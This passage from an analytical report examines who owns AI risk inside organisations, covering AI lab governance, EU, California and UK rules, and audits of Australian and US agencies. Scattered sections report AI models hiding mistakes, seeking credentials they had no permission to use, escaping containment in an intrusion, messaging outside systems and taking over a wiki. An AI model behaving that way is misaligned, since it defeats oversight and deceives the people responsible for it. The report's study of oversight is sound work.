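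Banks commonly use the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors revised in 2020. Managers who run the work form the first line and own its risks. Specialists in risk, compliance or security form the second line, and they advise and challenge the managers. Internal auditors form the third line. They check the work of the other two and report to the board rather than to the managers they examine.

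The model gives a firm the kind of forums Bovens describes, with people whose job is to ask questions. It also protects independence, which Uber's self-driving unit lacked when its head of operations was also its safety manager. However, while the model separates managers from the people who check their work, it does not connect one team of managers to another. If the retailer assigns one risk specialist to data and another to payments, the second line has the same gap as the first. The auditors could find that gap, but an audit the following January would come long after the refunds. Managers may also start to treat risk as the specialists' problem, although the model makes managers responsible for it.

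### Review gates

A review gate stops work at a set point until somebody approves it. Gates suit AI agents in one respect, because a release is a natural time to test the combination. However, deciding which changes count as a release is difficult. BCG's *What Happens When AI Stops Asking Permission* (2025) warns that firms often give a successful agent more autonomy or new capabilities, and that these upgrades may not trigger a comprehensive review even though they could have dramatic effects.

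Most gates would not have caught the retailer's changes, because the May change was a request from the warehouse and the July change looked like a shorter prompt. A gate would have caught both if it depended on what the agent could do after the change, regardless of who requested it.

| Measure | April | After the May change | After the July change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest payment the agent can make without an employee | $50 | $500 | $500 |
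| Test cases with conflicting policies that the agent passes to an employee, out of 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 |

A program can compute both numbers after every change and require a full review if either has changed. With this check, the agent's owner would have had to approve a tenfold rise in May. In July she would have seen that the agent had stopped asking for help with conflicting policies. A reviewer who then tested it on a copy of the live index would have found the old page.

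This kind of gate could not have caught the old page becoming harmful in June, because nobody changed anything then. The retailer would also need an expiry date on the page.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, sensibly requires a new assessment if a significant change in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as an important new feature, makes the earlier report no longer reasonably applicable. This works if the earlier report states its assumptions, because nobody can work out from a score of 99 per cent alone when the report has stopped applying.

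### Oversight by the board

Nobody below the top executives could make them justify their answer to the two OpenAI employees who complained about monitoring, but a board of directors can. It can demand reports, reverse decisions and dismiss the chief executive. But directors meet only occasionally and learn most of what they know from the executives they oversee, so they are unlikely to notice an outdated policy page themselves. It is more useful for them to ask whether anyone is checking for such pages.

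OpenAI has one of the few board committees with a public record on such matters. In 2024, the company made its Safety and Security Committee an independent oversight committee of the board, chaired by Zico Kolter (*An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024). Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's move away from nonprofit control, says that since the company restructured in October 2025, the committee has belonged to the board of the nonprofit that oversees the company. The group also says the committee can require precautions, including halting a release.

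Kolter testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model and that its requests for more information had held up other models. He said that nobody had resisted. This is good evidence that the committee uses its power, though OpenAI has not disclosed which models it delayed or why.

Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee can do more than this. Its members are part-time, and the group found no public sign that they have their own staff. In September, Kolter was the only member of the nonprofit's board who did not also sit on the company's board. It is also unknown whether anyone told the committee about the containment failures before the Hugging Face intrusion. Although a committee can delay a model that executives submit for approval, it cannot question a decision it doesn't know about,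 such as restarting a test.

### Who decides at OpenAI

The *Preparedness Framework* covers severe harm in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up its own development. Staff first test what a model can do and write a Capabilities Report. If the model has crossed a threshold, a Safeguards Report describes the protections against each way it could cause severe harm and estimates the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI employees, reviews these reports. It can recommend release or stronger safeguards, or ask for more testing.

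The chief executive, or somebody he designates, then decides and formally accepts the remaining risk. OpenAI says explicitly that its leaders can decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". The leaders also appoint the group's members for one-year terms and choose its chair. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, urges OpenAI to end its leaders' power to override the group.

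The arrangement's one merit for accountability is that the chief executive or his delegate decides alone and cannot later attribute the decision to a panel. But the experts who best understand the risk can't stop a release, and the person they advise decides whether they keep their seats. If OpenAI did what the institute wants, it would have a stronger check on releases, but it would be less obvious whom to blame for a bad one, since either the executive or the panel could have prevented it.

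The text dates from April 2025 and no longer matches how OpenAI is governed. Not For Private Gain points out that it does not mention the committee's new powers or that OpenAI now consists of a company and a nonprofit. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the text in August 2026. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* adds that the company paused its largest planned training run of one kind while it prepared the new version and strengthened its safeguards.

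In November, OpenAI described a system of review gates. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to 日本時事新聞's summary, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before each new stage. The review covers both the model and its protections. The Safety Advisory Group may examine these decisions, and the board's committee oversees them.

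The gate before internal deployment matters most for risks that cross teams. Until then, a model runs in an isolated environment. Afterwards it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure, so a weakness that only the training team knew about can affect everybody. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, also proposes a gate within the research stage. It would require structured safety documentation, ideally as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, before any frontier model's training run at that stage continues.

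Stopping a model is now technically easy. A central control room can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, whatever the individual researcher's program does, but giving the order may take longer. On 20 September, a model in training sent questions to an outside chatbot through a badly configured network service. According to 日本時事新聞, a monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the job. A faster switch would shorten a similar incident only if the person checking is allowed to use it and knows how sure they must be before doing so.

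OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that will evaluate its models and safeguards from inside the company. This adds people who assess risk, but OpenAI still makes the decision.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and IBM

Under the Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic followed from October 2024 until February 2026, the chief executive and a designated employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, jointly decided whether a model was safe enough to train further or release. Before going ahead, they had to send their decision and the supporting reports to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the directors. The officer also received employees' reports of violations and had to tell the board about serious ones.

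This looks like a stronger check than OpenAI's advisory group because the officer takes part in the decision itself, but it is less independent than it appears. Jared Kaplan, who took the post in 2024, was also a co-founder and the chief science officer, so he was judging the results of research he helped to lead. A bank using the three lines model would try to keep those jobs apart. But an outsider without his knowledge or standing might have found it harder to say no.

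An officer's power also depends on the company's rules. If a rule requires a pause under a certain condition, the officer only has to show that the condition is met. Without the rule, the officer has to persuade colleagues that pausing is worthwhile, when a competitor may be about to release something. Version 3.0 of the policy retreated from commitments to pause, and the Future of Life Institute urges Anthropic to reverse this.

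Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025, a suitable governance body reviews the response when a model comes close to a dangerous capability. The framework gives three examples of such bodies: DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and a compliance council at its parent company, Google. If people could misuse the capability, the model cannot be generally released until such a body accepts the argument that the safeguards are adequate. The councils include people from research, policy and law. But because the framework lists several possible bodies, an outsider cannot tell which one would decide in a given case, or who on it would answer for a mistake.

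IBM sells AI and is also a large user of it, so the governance system it describes publicly resembles one that another big company might build. Each business unit has a "focal point", an employee who looks for ethical problems in the unit's projects and refers the difficult ones to a central AI Ethics Board with members from across the firm. A committee of senior executives oversees the board. The system can handle thousands of projects because the focal points settle most questions locally. But local review could also miss the retailer's problem, because each team's focal point would have seen only one harmless change and had no reason to refer it.

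| | OpenAI | Anthropic, until February 2026 | Google DeepMind | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the risk | Testing staff, then the Safety Advisory Group | Internal testing teams | Internal testing teams | A focal point in each business unit |
| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | Internal teams, sometimes with outside experts | The teams that write the safety argument | Focal points |
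| Who decides | Chief executive or delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer together | A governance council | AI Ethics Board, for projects referred to it |
| Who else can stop a release | The board and its safety committee | The board | Google's senior management | Senior executives |
| Who owns a risk that crosses teams | Nobody by name, though the chief executive accepts the remaining risk | The officer, for risks under the policy | No individual | The board, once somebody refers it |

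The three laboratories built these procedures for catastrophic risks from powerful models, so they do not cover ordinary failures, including most of what can go wrong in a product. OpenAI's framework covers risks such as biological weapons but not flattery, so the Safety Advisory Group had no duty under it to consider the sycophantic update of 2025. The agents' message board came closer to being covered, because OpenAI lists models that undermine their own safeguards, for example by colluding with the models that oversee them, as a subject for research. But OpenAI had not made this one of the categories with thresholds that can hold up a release.

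### The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team

In August 2026, a disagreement about how OpenAI was organised raised the question of whether a company can safely divide responsibility for risks by subject. The Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. According to the newspaper, senior staff in existing teams took over its work, with separate people responsible for biological risk and for cybersecurity.

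OpenAI denied the Financial Times report that it had disbanded its Preparedness team. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*. The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, defending the change as a "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development".

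Both sides agree that different people lead the work on different subjects, but they disagree about whether those people still form a team. Constantin concluded in the original article that no single team now had the whole picture, while OpenAI says Jain does. In May, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* had listed a Head of Preparedness among the people who could propose changes to its rules. The spokesperson's statement did not mention that post.

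Dividing risks by subject lets specialists judge the risks they understand. An expert on biological viruses is unlikely to be the best judge of a computer attack, and a specialist who works alongside the people training a model will hear about problems sooner. The three subjects also match the three categories in the *Preparedness Framework*, so each category has a leader.

The July intrusion shows where the division could fail. A cybersecurity lead would have recognised the attack on Hugging Face as part of the job. But the notes that agents left on a package server in May were not clearly about cybersecurity, biology or self-improvement, and the people defending the server worked under the chief information security officer. If something similar happened under the new arrangement, Jain could coordinate the subject leads who report to her, but someone would also have to coordinate her staff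 with the security staff.

However, the intrusion is not evidence that the old arrangement was better, because the Preparedness team still existed in May, June and early July, according to the newspaper. Who Jain reports to may matter more than what changed afterwards. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reports that OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice-president in July, as the previous head of safety left. Integration brings the safety specialists closer to the work, but they may find it harder to delay that work if they report to the person responsible for finishing it.

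### What the law requires inside a firm

Most AI laws apply to companies and let them decide how to divide the work. A few also require companies to allocate responsibility internally in some way.

| Rule | Who must follow it | What it requires inside the firm | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Developers of the most capable models, if they have signed | Assign four kinds of responsibility for systemic risk | In use; the European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duties since August 2026 |
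| EU AI Act, quality management | Providers of high-risk systems | An accountability framework for managers and staff | Postponed until December 2027 for most listed uses |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers of frontier models | Governance practices that put the firm's published safety framework into effect | In force since January 2026 |
| UK Senior Managers Regime | Banks, insurers and most other financial firms | A named senior manager for each area | In force for banks since 2016; reforms under way |

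The EU Code is the most specific about AI. Developers can choose to follow it to show that they meet the AI Act's duties on "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. Its signatories must assign responsibility for overseeing systemic risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring how its owners manage it, and providing independent assurance that the process works.

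The Code also describes an allocation of responsibility that regulators will presume to be adequate, and that closely resembles the three lines model. A board committee or similar body oversees the risk. The executives who run research or product development own it. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them, and must not also run the activities that create the risk. Auditors provide assurance. A company that puts safety and research under one vice-president could still comply if a different executive did the monitoring, but it would have to identify that executive.

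OpenAI publicly assigns responsibility to legal entities. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with the California law. OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for complying with the EU Code, and its directors oversee systemic risk for EU purposes. Regulators can see which company to contact, but the published allocation doesn't identify the executive responsible for a particular risk, such as agents escaping from a test. OpenAI may have recorded that internally.

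Article 17 of the AI Act is closer to the retailer's problem. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to have an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff for everything in its quality management, including data, testing and incident reports. It does not explicitly require the provider to say who is responsible for how those parts interact, but a provider would almost certainly notice that question when writing the framework. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May to postpone them until December 2027 for most of the uses on the Act's list, and longer for AI built into regulated products.

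The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system or has one developed and puts its name on it, and the deployer, which uses it. Deployers of high-risk systems must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Giving a reviewer three minutes per decision would probably not satisfy this requirement, which is close to Romanchuk and Bondar's pairing of authority with capacity. A retailer that builds an agent on another company's model and uses it under its own name is both provider and deployer of that agent, so the Act's split does little to divide responsibility among the retailer's data, platform and product teams. Refunds are also not on the high-risk list, although decisions about people's creditworthiness are.

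California's SB 53 applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train the largest models. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, including the internal governance that makes sure staff follow it. The law lets each company decide how to structure that governance. It also protects employees who report serious dangers and requires an anonymous channel for such reports. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework.

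That last provision gives a company a reason to promise less. Not For Private Gain complains that OpenAI meets the law with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a "watered-down version" of its *Preparedness Framework*. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group determines whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are sufficient, while the newer framework mentions the group mainly as a source of recommendations. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its approach and that the new framework applied the relevant parts to particular legal duties. The new framework also refers readers to the older one for details of who decides on deployment, so it is unclear how much of the older one a court could enforce.

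### A named manager in British finance

Britain's rules for financial firms go furthest towards requiring an owner, though they are not about AI. After the 2008 financial crisis, investigators often could not tell which executive had been responsible for a bank's failures, and Parliament responded with the Senior Managers Regime. A bank must give regulators a statement of each senior manager's responsibilities and a map showing how they fit together. In larger firms, every activity and business area must have a senior manager responsible for it, so leaving one unassigned is itself a breach.

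If the firm breaks a rule, the regulator can act against the manager responsible for that area, but only if it proves that the manager did not take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably have been expected to take. This test avoids the difficulty in Tibebu and Shemtaga's theorem, because the regulator examines what the manager did about a kind of failure and does not need to know how probable the particular failure was.

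A regulator can hold a manager personally accountable for how a firm oversees a supplier. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them lost access to their accounts. A sister company had built and run the system, and TSB's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, had relied on its assurances that it was ready. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined him £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to make sure TSB managed this supplier properly. TSB had already paid £48.65 million in fines.

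The regulator blamed Abarca, who had not written the faulty software, for accepting another organisation's assurance without enough checking. Trusting that the index is clean is the same kind of fault. His penalty was small beside the bank's, but other managers could learn from it what "reasonable steps" meant in practice. If a British bank ran the refund agent, a senior manager would already be responsible for it, even if nobody had mentioned AI. But none of the duties in the table would require the retailer to name an owner for its refunds, although it remains liable to its customers under ordinary law.

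### One owner or several

Consultants and standards bodies disagree about whether AI risk should have one owner. BSI (2026), the British standards organisation, argues that AI governance needs a clear owner. CX Today's *AI Accountability* puts the lack of a single decision owner first in its list of places where governance fails. In *Deconstructing the Myth of the AI Risk Owner*, Minard and Mellendorf (2026) call the search for a single owner "misguided" and say only distributed accountability can work, provided it is explicit and enforced.

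The best argument for having one owner is that it gives that owner a stronger incentive to prevent failures. Suppose testing the complete agent takes a manager an afternoon, which she values at $200. Skipping the test leaves a 1 per cent chance of a failure that would cost whoever is accountable $50,000 of their budget. If she alone is accountable, skipping it costs her an average of $500 (0.01 × $50,000), so she runs the test. If three departments split the loss equally, skipping it costs each an average of about $167, which is less than $200, so nobody runs it. If each department would lose the full $50,000, the test is worthwhile for her again, but she may hope that one of the others will run it.

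The case for shared ownership is that no single person at the retailer understands the index, the permissions and the prompt well enough to see every dangerous combination. A single owner therefore depends on what others tell her, and they may tell her less if they believe that risk is her job. In *Who should own AI?*, Smith (2026) finds from a survey of 2,891 European leaders that accountability for complex outcomes is already spread across levels and departments. She concludes that naming an owner matters less than building accountability into decision rights, performance reviews and managers' authority.

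The experiments with AI teams support part of each argument. In the only reliable arrangement, a safety lead owned the whole program, and written requirements gave every coding agent an explicit duty to the whole program as well as to its own piece.

Minard and Mellendorf reject a single owner for all of a company's AI risk, from hiring software to chatbots, while CX Today wants a single owner for a particular decision. These positions are largely compatible, because a firm can give each agent a different owner without putting anyone in charge of them all. CX Today also gives figures suggesting that no department holds more than a quarter of the responsibility for AI governance, with IT at 25 per cent and risk management at 18 per cent. It presents this as fragmentation, but the figures do not show whether anybody owned the connections between departments, so Minard and Mellendorf could read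 them as a sensible division of labour.

The panel of experts that MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG consulted in September 2026 also left open whether an AI agent should have one owner or several. Most members objected to treating agents as autonomous decision makers, but that objection is compatible with either view, and the recommendations that followed combined both. An earlier panel considered whether one team should manage responsible AI or whether firms should distribute accountability across the enterprise. It concluded that a central team is required, as reported in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing RAI Requires a Central Team*. But a central team can write rules and train people without owning any particular agent.

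One of the two remaining disagreements is about authority across departments. People who want a single owner have to let her overrule managers who don't report to her, at least to stop something. Those who prefer shared ownership would leave each manager in control and rely on an agreement about who decides what, but this fails if two managers disagree while the agent is paying out money.

The other is about consequences. Suppose the retailer's head of platform set the $500 limit correctly for the warehouse, followed every rule and knew nothing about the prompt. If only the agent's owner is accountable for the wrong refunds, the platform head's performance review is unaffected, and he has little reason to ask next time who else uses a permission role. If he shares the accountability, he has a reason to ask, but the firm holds him accountable for a combination of limit and prompt that he could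 not see and had no authority to change.

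## What audits, surveys and disclosures find

The retailer's head of platform can show a matrix that lists him as accountable for payment limits. An auditor would ask which limits he had changed in the past year and who had checked them. Government auditors and financial supervisors have begun to ask organisations that use AI such questions. They have mostly examined ordinary models and chat tools rather than agents, but they can demand internal documents, which researchers and journalists usually cannot.

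### The Australian tax office

In May 2024 the Australian Taxation Office was using 43 of its own AI models, some of them to help check claims for work-related expenses. For the Australian National Audit Office's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence at the Australian Taxation Office* (2025), auditors read two years of minutes from four senior committees and looked closely at the tax office's 14 most recently released models. They judged its arrangements for governing AI "partly effective".

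The tax office had plenty of committees, but several did little of what their titles suggested.

| Body | Role on paper | What the auditors found |
|---|---|---|
| Data and Analytics Committee | Endorsed the AI strategy in October 2022 | The tax office dissolved it two months later and gave its duties to another committee |
| Business Automation Governance Committee, from June 2021 | "Fulfil" the AI strategy | The tax office told the auditors that it had no formal role in the strategy |
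| Data Ethics Review Panel, from November 2021 | Settle ethical questions that staff referred to it | It had never met by April 2024 |
| Generative AI group, from November 2023 | Oversee staff use of public AI tools | Governance bodies received no reports on whether staff followed its policy |

The tax office's own rules required an ethics assessment for each model, but the auditors found that in August 2024 it had not completed one for 74 per cent of the models in use. The panel may therefore never have met because the assessments that would have raised difficult questions were unfinished, rather than because there were no such questions.

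The executive committee discussed AI five times in the two years, each time because another committee or the chief financial officer had raised it. One assistant commissioner was responsible for carrying out the AI strategy, but the tax office had not clearly defined what other divisions had to do, although several were paying for it.

Staff had mostly defined who did what during the design of the 14 recent models. The auditors found no evidence that anyone regularly monitored the models' performance after release. The tax office also had a scheme that made people responsible for its data, but acknowledged that the scheme did not yet fully cover what the models produced.

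The Australian Taxation Office agreed to all seven recommendations, including one to define who is accountable for each model and system, and repeated this publicly in *ATO welcomes ANAO audit report on Governance of AI* (2025). It had already set up a new committee above the three surviving bodies in September 2024. In November it named its chief data officer as the accountable official for AI, as government policy required. Staff now know who is accountable, but this official also heads the division that carries out the AI strategy and manages both of the tax office's main AI-related risks.

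The tax office did not expect to be regularly monitoring all its models until December 2026. *Australian Taxation Office*, part of the audit office's 2026–27 programme, still lists IT and data governance among the tax office's main risks. The audit office has also proposed a follow-up audit, *Data governance in the Australian Taxation Office*, which could show whether the new committee does more than the old ones did.

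### Chat tools in American veterans' hospitals

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs a national health service and gives its staff two general-purpose chat tools that they may use with patients' information. Its Office of Inspector General (OIG) examined the tools between October 2025 and February 2026 for its *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026). The inspectors interviewed leaders, read internal documents and sorted 135 prompts that staff had shared with one another. Seventy-nine of the prompts were clinical, mostly for writing notes on patients. The inspectors used one of the tools, Copilot Chat, to help analyse the interviews and checked its output against the originals.

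The National AI Institute in the health service and the chief AI officer's team in the IT department both promoted the tools, but no formal agreement set out how they would divide the work. MeriTalk's *VHA's AI Use Poses Potential Patient Safety Risk, OIG Says* quotes the inspectors' earlier description of "an informal collaboration" between the two leaders. Neither office coordinated with the National Center for Patient Safety before giving the tools to clinical staff. The centre's AI lead told the inspectors that patient safety should be involved "even for awareness", but had secured only one meeting with the part of the health service that includes the AI institute.

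VA's AI leaders compared the chat tools with search engines and stressed the responsibility of the person using them. One said the official guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". The leaders had some support for this, because the White House budget office had told agencies to remove unnecessary bureaucracy. But VA was also testing Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to a medical appointment and drafts the note. VA classed the scribe as high-impact, which meant testing before release, continuing monitoring and extra human oversight. Staff were using the chat tools for similar notes with none of these safeguards. VA had attached the safeguards to the scribe instead of to note drafting, so the same risk had an owner only when staff used the scribe.

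The health service's reporting system receives about 180,000 reports of errors and near misses a year. The inspectors searched it and found no mention of AI. This is weak evidence of how often the tools cause harm, because the reporting form had no category for AI and nothing in a patient's record marked which notes a chat tool had drafted. The patient safety centre had asked for an AI category in 2025, but VA shares the system with the Defense Department's health agency, and the two had not formally decided whether to add one. In a study that the inspectors cite, AI invented material at a rate of 1.5 per cent, and 44 per cent of those inventions could have affected diagnosis or treatment if nobody had corrected them.

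VA began to respond before the review was finished. After VA OIG issued an early warning in January, *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), VA gave the patient safety centre a seat on an AI subcommittee and made plans for the missing category. It accepted two of the three final recommendations outright and the other, to define permitted uses and who oversees them, only "in principle". The target date for all three is April 2027. A working group chaired jointly by the two AI offices will write the guidance. This makes their collaboration formal, but it still has two chairs, neither of them from patient safety.

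### Reviews by financial supervisors

*Beware the gap* (2024), a report by the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), covers 624 uses of AI at 23 banks, lenders, insurers and financial advice firms as of December 2023. ASIC later met 12 of the firms. It chose the 23 because it thought they were likely to use AI, so the sample does not represent the industry. ASIC also did not test what happened to customers.

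The least prepared firms had not thought about AI governance. Others relied on their existing rules and had an owner for each model or business unit, but not always a senior executive accountable for AI overall. Seven firms had a committee for AI or were creating one. The weaker committees met rarely and had vague mandates. One firm required staff to enter every model in a central register, but discovered while answering ASIC's questions that some were missing.

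Another firm used a model to predict which loan applicants would fail to repay. About ten months after its release, a senior committee learned from an internal report that staff had built the model with "limited understanding" of the supplier's platform and could not explain its scores. The firm kept using the model for several months before replacing it. Unlike in the retailer's case, someone had noticed the problem and told people with authority. The firm may have lacked a rule for what to do next, or its managers may have thought that an unexplained score was better than none.

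ASIC did not name the firms, so there are no public replies to compare with its findings. Of the 14 that planned to use more AI, 13 were also planning or making improvements to their governance, and only one appeared to have improved its governance first. ASIC began to follow up with several of the firms in March 2025, according to a later update to *ASIC Report Warns of AI Governance Gaps in Australia's Financial Services Sector* (Werner, 2024). Mallesons' *ASIC and APRA issue call to action on artificial intelligence* reports that ASIC more recently sent firms a letter on cyber threats and told them to put the letter before their boards and risk committees.

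The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) examined a group of large banks, insurers and pension trustees in late 2025. All were using AI, and many were trying it for work such as sorting insurance claims and processing loan applications. Most knew that existing rules applied to AI, but APRA (2026) found that few had put governance into practice. Firms were weak at monitoring AI after release, controlling changes to it and retiring it.

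APRA also found that firms' checks on AI were often fragmented across cyber security, data governance, privacy, procurement and several other areas, although a single system can pose risks in all of them. Many internal auditors and risk specialists lacked the skills to assess AI, especially agents, and boards relied too much on suppliers' presentations. A firm with these weaknesses could have three lines of defence without anyone having examined the whole system.

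APRA now expects firms to have "ownership and accountability across the AI lifecycle", from design to retirement. The retailer could satisfy a narrow reading of this by naming a different owner for each stage, but it had already done that when the agent paid the wrong refunds. APRA's separate demand for integrated assurance addresses the problem more directly. In its letter, APRA threatens enforcement but doesn't say how many firms it examined or how many had each weakness, so outsiders have only the words "few" and "many" to judge how common the weaknesses are.

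British supervisors have reported less about who is responsible for what. At a meeting in October 2025, the Prudential Regulation Authority told banks that they were inconsistently applying its expectations for managing models, according to Jaywing's *The PRA's AI roundtable*. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that the Senior Managers Regime includes no prescribed responsibility for AI, so each firm decides which manager is responsible for it. A British review, summarised in Grant Thornton's *Mills Review*, describes five roles for people, from operating an AI system to observing it. Grant Thornton expects that as AI systems become more autonomous, managers will find it harder to show boards how they control the systems.

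### Judging AI laboratories from outside

No public auditor has examined an AI laboratory the way Australia's national auditor examined the country's tax office. Outside groups such as the Future of Life Institute and Not For Private Gain assess how the laboratories govern themselves. Their criticisms of OpenAI and Anthropic about who is accountable for risks mostly concern written rules, such as the power of OpenAI's leaders to overrule their safety advisers. Written rules are worth assessing because it is hard for anyone to use a power against a chief executive if no document grants it.

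Someone grading the tax office on its documents might have given it credit for an ethics panel that had never met. Zico Kolter's testimony shows that the safety committee of OpenAI's board uses its power, but outsiders have no equivalent of the minutes, which would show how often executives rejected advice.

The companies also control much of the technical evidence. The EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry*, an online reference work, notes that they design their own tests for dangerous capabilities and decide which results to publish. It also cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut the time for some safety tests to a few days. An assessor could learn of such a cut through a journalist's sources, but probably not from a policy that says only that testing takes place.

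After the Hugging Face intrusion, investigators from METR and Redwood Research had unusually good access to agents' transcripts, but not to managers' decisions. The four organisations that OpenAI has since invited to work inside the company may see more. For accountability, whether they can ask who approved a release and publish the answer matters more than how many models they can test.

### Surveys of who is accountable

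Surveys cover more firms than auditors can, but they rely on what people say about their own firms. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority found that 84 per cent of the firms it surveyed had an individual accountable for their approach to AI, according to a guide by GLACIS, a vendor. Most firms also reported three or more accountable people or bodies. Taken alone, the first finding would suggest that nearly every firm had an owner for AI, and the second might suggest that responsibility was badly divided.

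Both can be true of one firm. The retailer could name its head of engineering as accountable for its approach to AI, and also list the head of data, the head of platform and the product manager. No one could tell from these answers that nobody was testing the complete agent. A more useful question would be "Who can stop this system's payments tonight without asking anyone?", because it requires the firm to name someone or admit that it can't.

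Small changes in wording also change what a survey question means. "Who is accountable for AI?" asks about the organisation chart, "Who should be?" asks for an opinion, and "Who would get the blame?" asks for a prediction about internal politics. Gaetano (2026), in *Who gets blamed when AI goes wrong?*, reports that studies have found a wide range of answers, including the chief technology officer, the supplier and the board.

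Part of that range could come from who answers. At VA, the AI leaders stressed users' responsibility, while the patient safety centre's AI lead thought the centre should have been involved. They knew different parts of the work, and their answers also suited their positions.

Survey results on who is accountable for AI failures can depend on the mix of roles surveyed. Suppose that 60 per cent of chief executives would hold the technology chief accountable, but only 20 per cent of technology chiefs would name themselves. If four in five respondents are chief executives, 52 per cent of the sample will name the technology chief (0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 20). If four in five are technology chiefs, 28 per cent will. Either figure could be reported as the view of "executives". Researchers therefore need to publish results for each role and, ideally, survey several people in the same firm, since disagreement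 between them is itself a sign that ownership is unclear.

Companies that sell governance software or advice pay for much of this research. They choose the questions, often recruit people who are already interested in the subject, and can leave disappointing results unpublished. They have little to gain from reporting that their customers are managing well. The questions can also invite agreement. For example, few of the executives in the survey analysed at Credo AI were likely to call audit trails unimportant, since calling them important required nothing further of them.

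Deloitte's *Banking on trust* introduces an index of how well banks govern AI. To show why it is needed, the report says that financial services had more publicly reported AI incidents and hazards in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. The rise may be real, but more use of AI and more attention from journalists would also produce it, and Deloitte advises companies on such problems. *Lack of AI governance leaves financial services vulnerable, senior leaders warn* (Whalen, 2026) describes research by the company Zango that calls for the same caution. Senior people in finance may well be worried, but that does not show how many firms lack an owner for AI risks.

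Regulators' surveys have the opposite bias to vendors' surveys, because firms know that a regulator may act on their answers and so have a reason to appear orderly. If vendors' surveys find gaps and regulators' surveys find accountable individuals, the difference may partly reflect who ran the survey.

### What OpenAI discloses about incidents

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published accounts of six incidents in which its models misbehaved. According to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), models hid mistakes, looked for credentials they had no permission to use, put files on public websites or passed messages between training runs that should have been separate. The earliest incident happened in October 2025, about eleven months before the public heard of it.

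OpenAI also announced a procedure for future cases. Any employee may flag a suspected incident, and the safety and alignment teams then assign it to one of three tracks.

| Track | OpenAI's target for publishing |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, usually a complex case involving other organisations | Longer, with no fixed number of days |

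These targets are voluntary, and legal or security duties can delay disclosure of the details. A six-day target is much stricter if the count starts at an employee's first report rather than at the reviewers' decision.

The procedure may also help inside the company. An employee who had seen the agents' message board in May could have flagged it for publication, and people who study models' behaviour would then have learned of it. This works only if the employee recognises that the behaviour is worth reporting. Staff whose request to disclose an incident is overruled can appeal to senior leaders, but those leaders have the most to lose from an embarrassing disclosure, and nobody outside the company hears the appeal.

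In early September, outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German software wiki. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for such cases, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The researchers could reconstruct the deleted pages because the wiki kept a history of edits, but outsiders have no such record of incidents on OpenAI's own servers.

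OpenAI argued that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the company had signed the EU Code of Practice, which gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Those reports go to the authorities, not the public, and an old wiki full of agents' posts fits neither category well. OpenAI's argument therefore has some merit, and its voluntary procedure covers cases that the Code leaves out.

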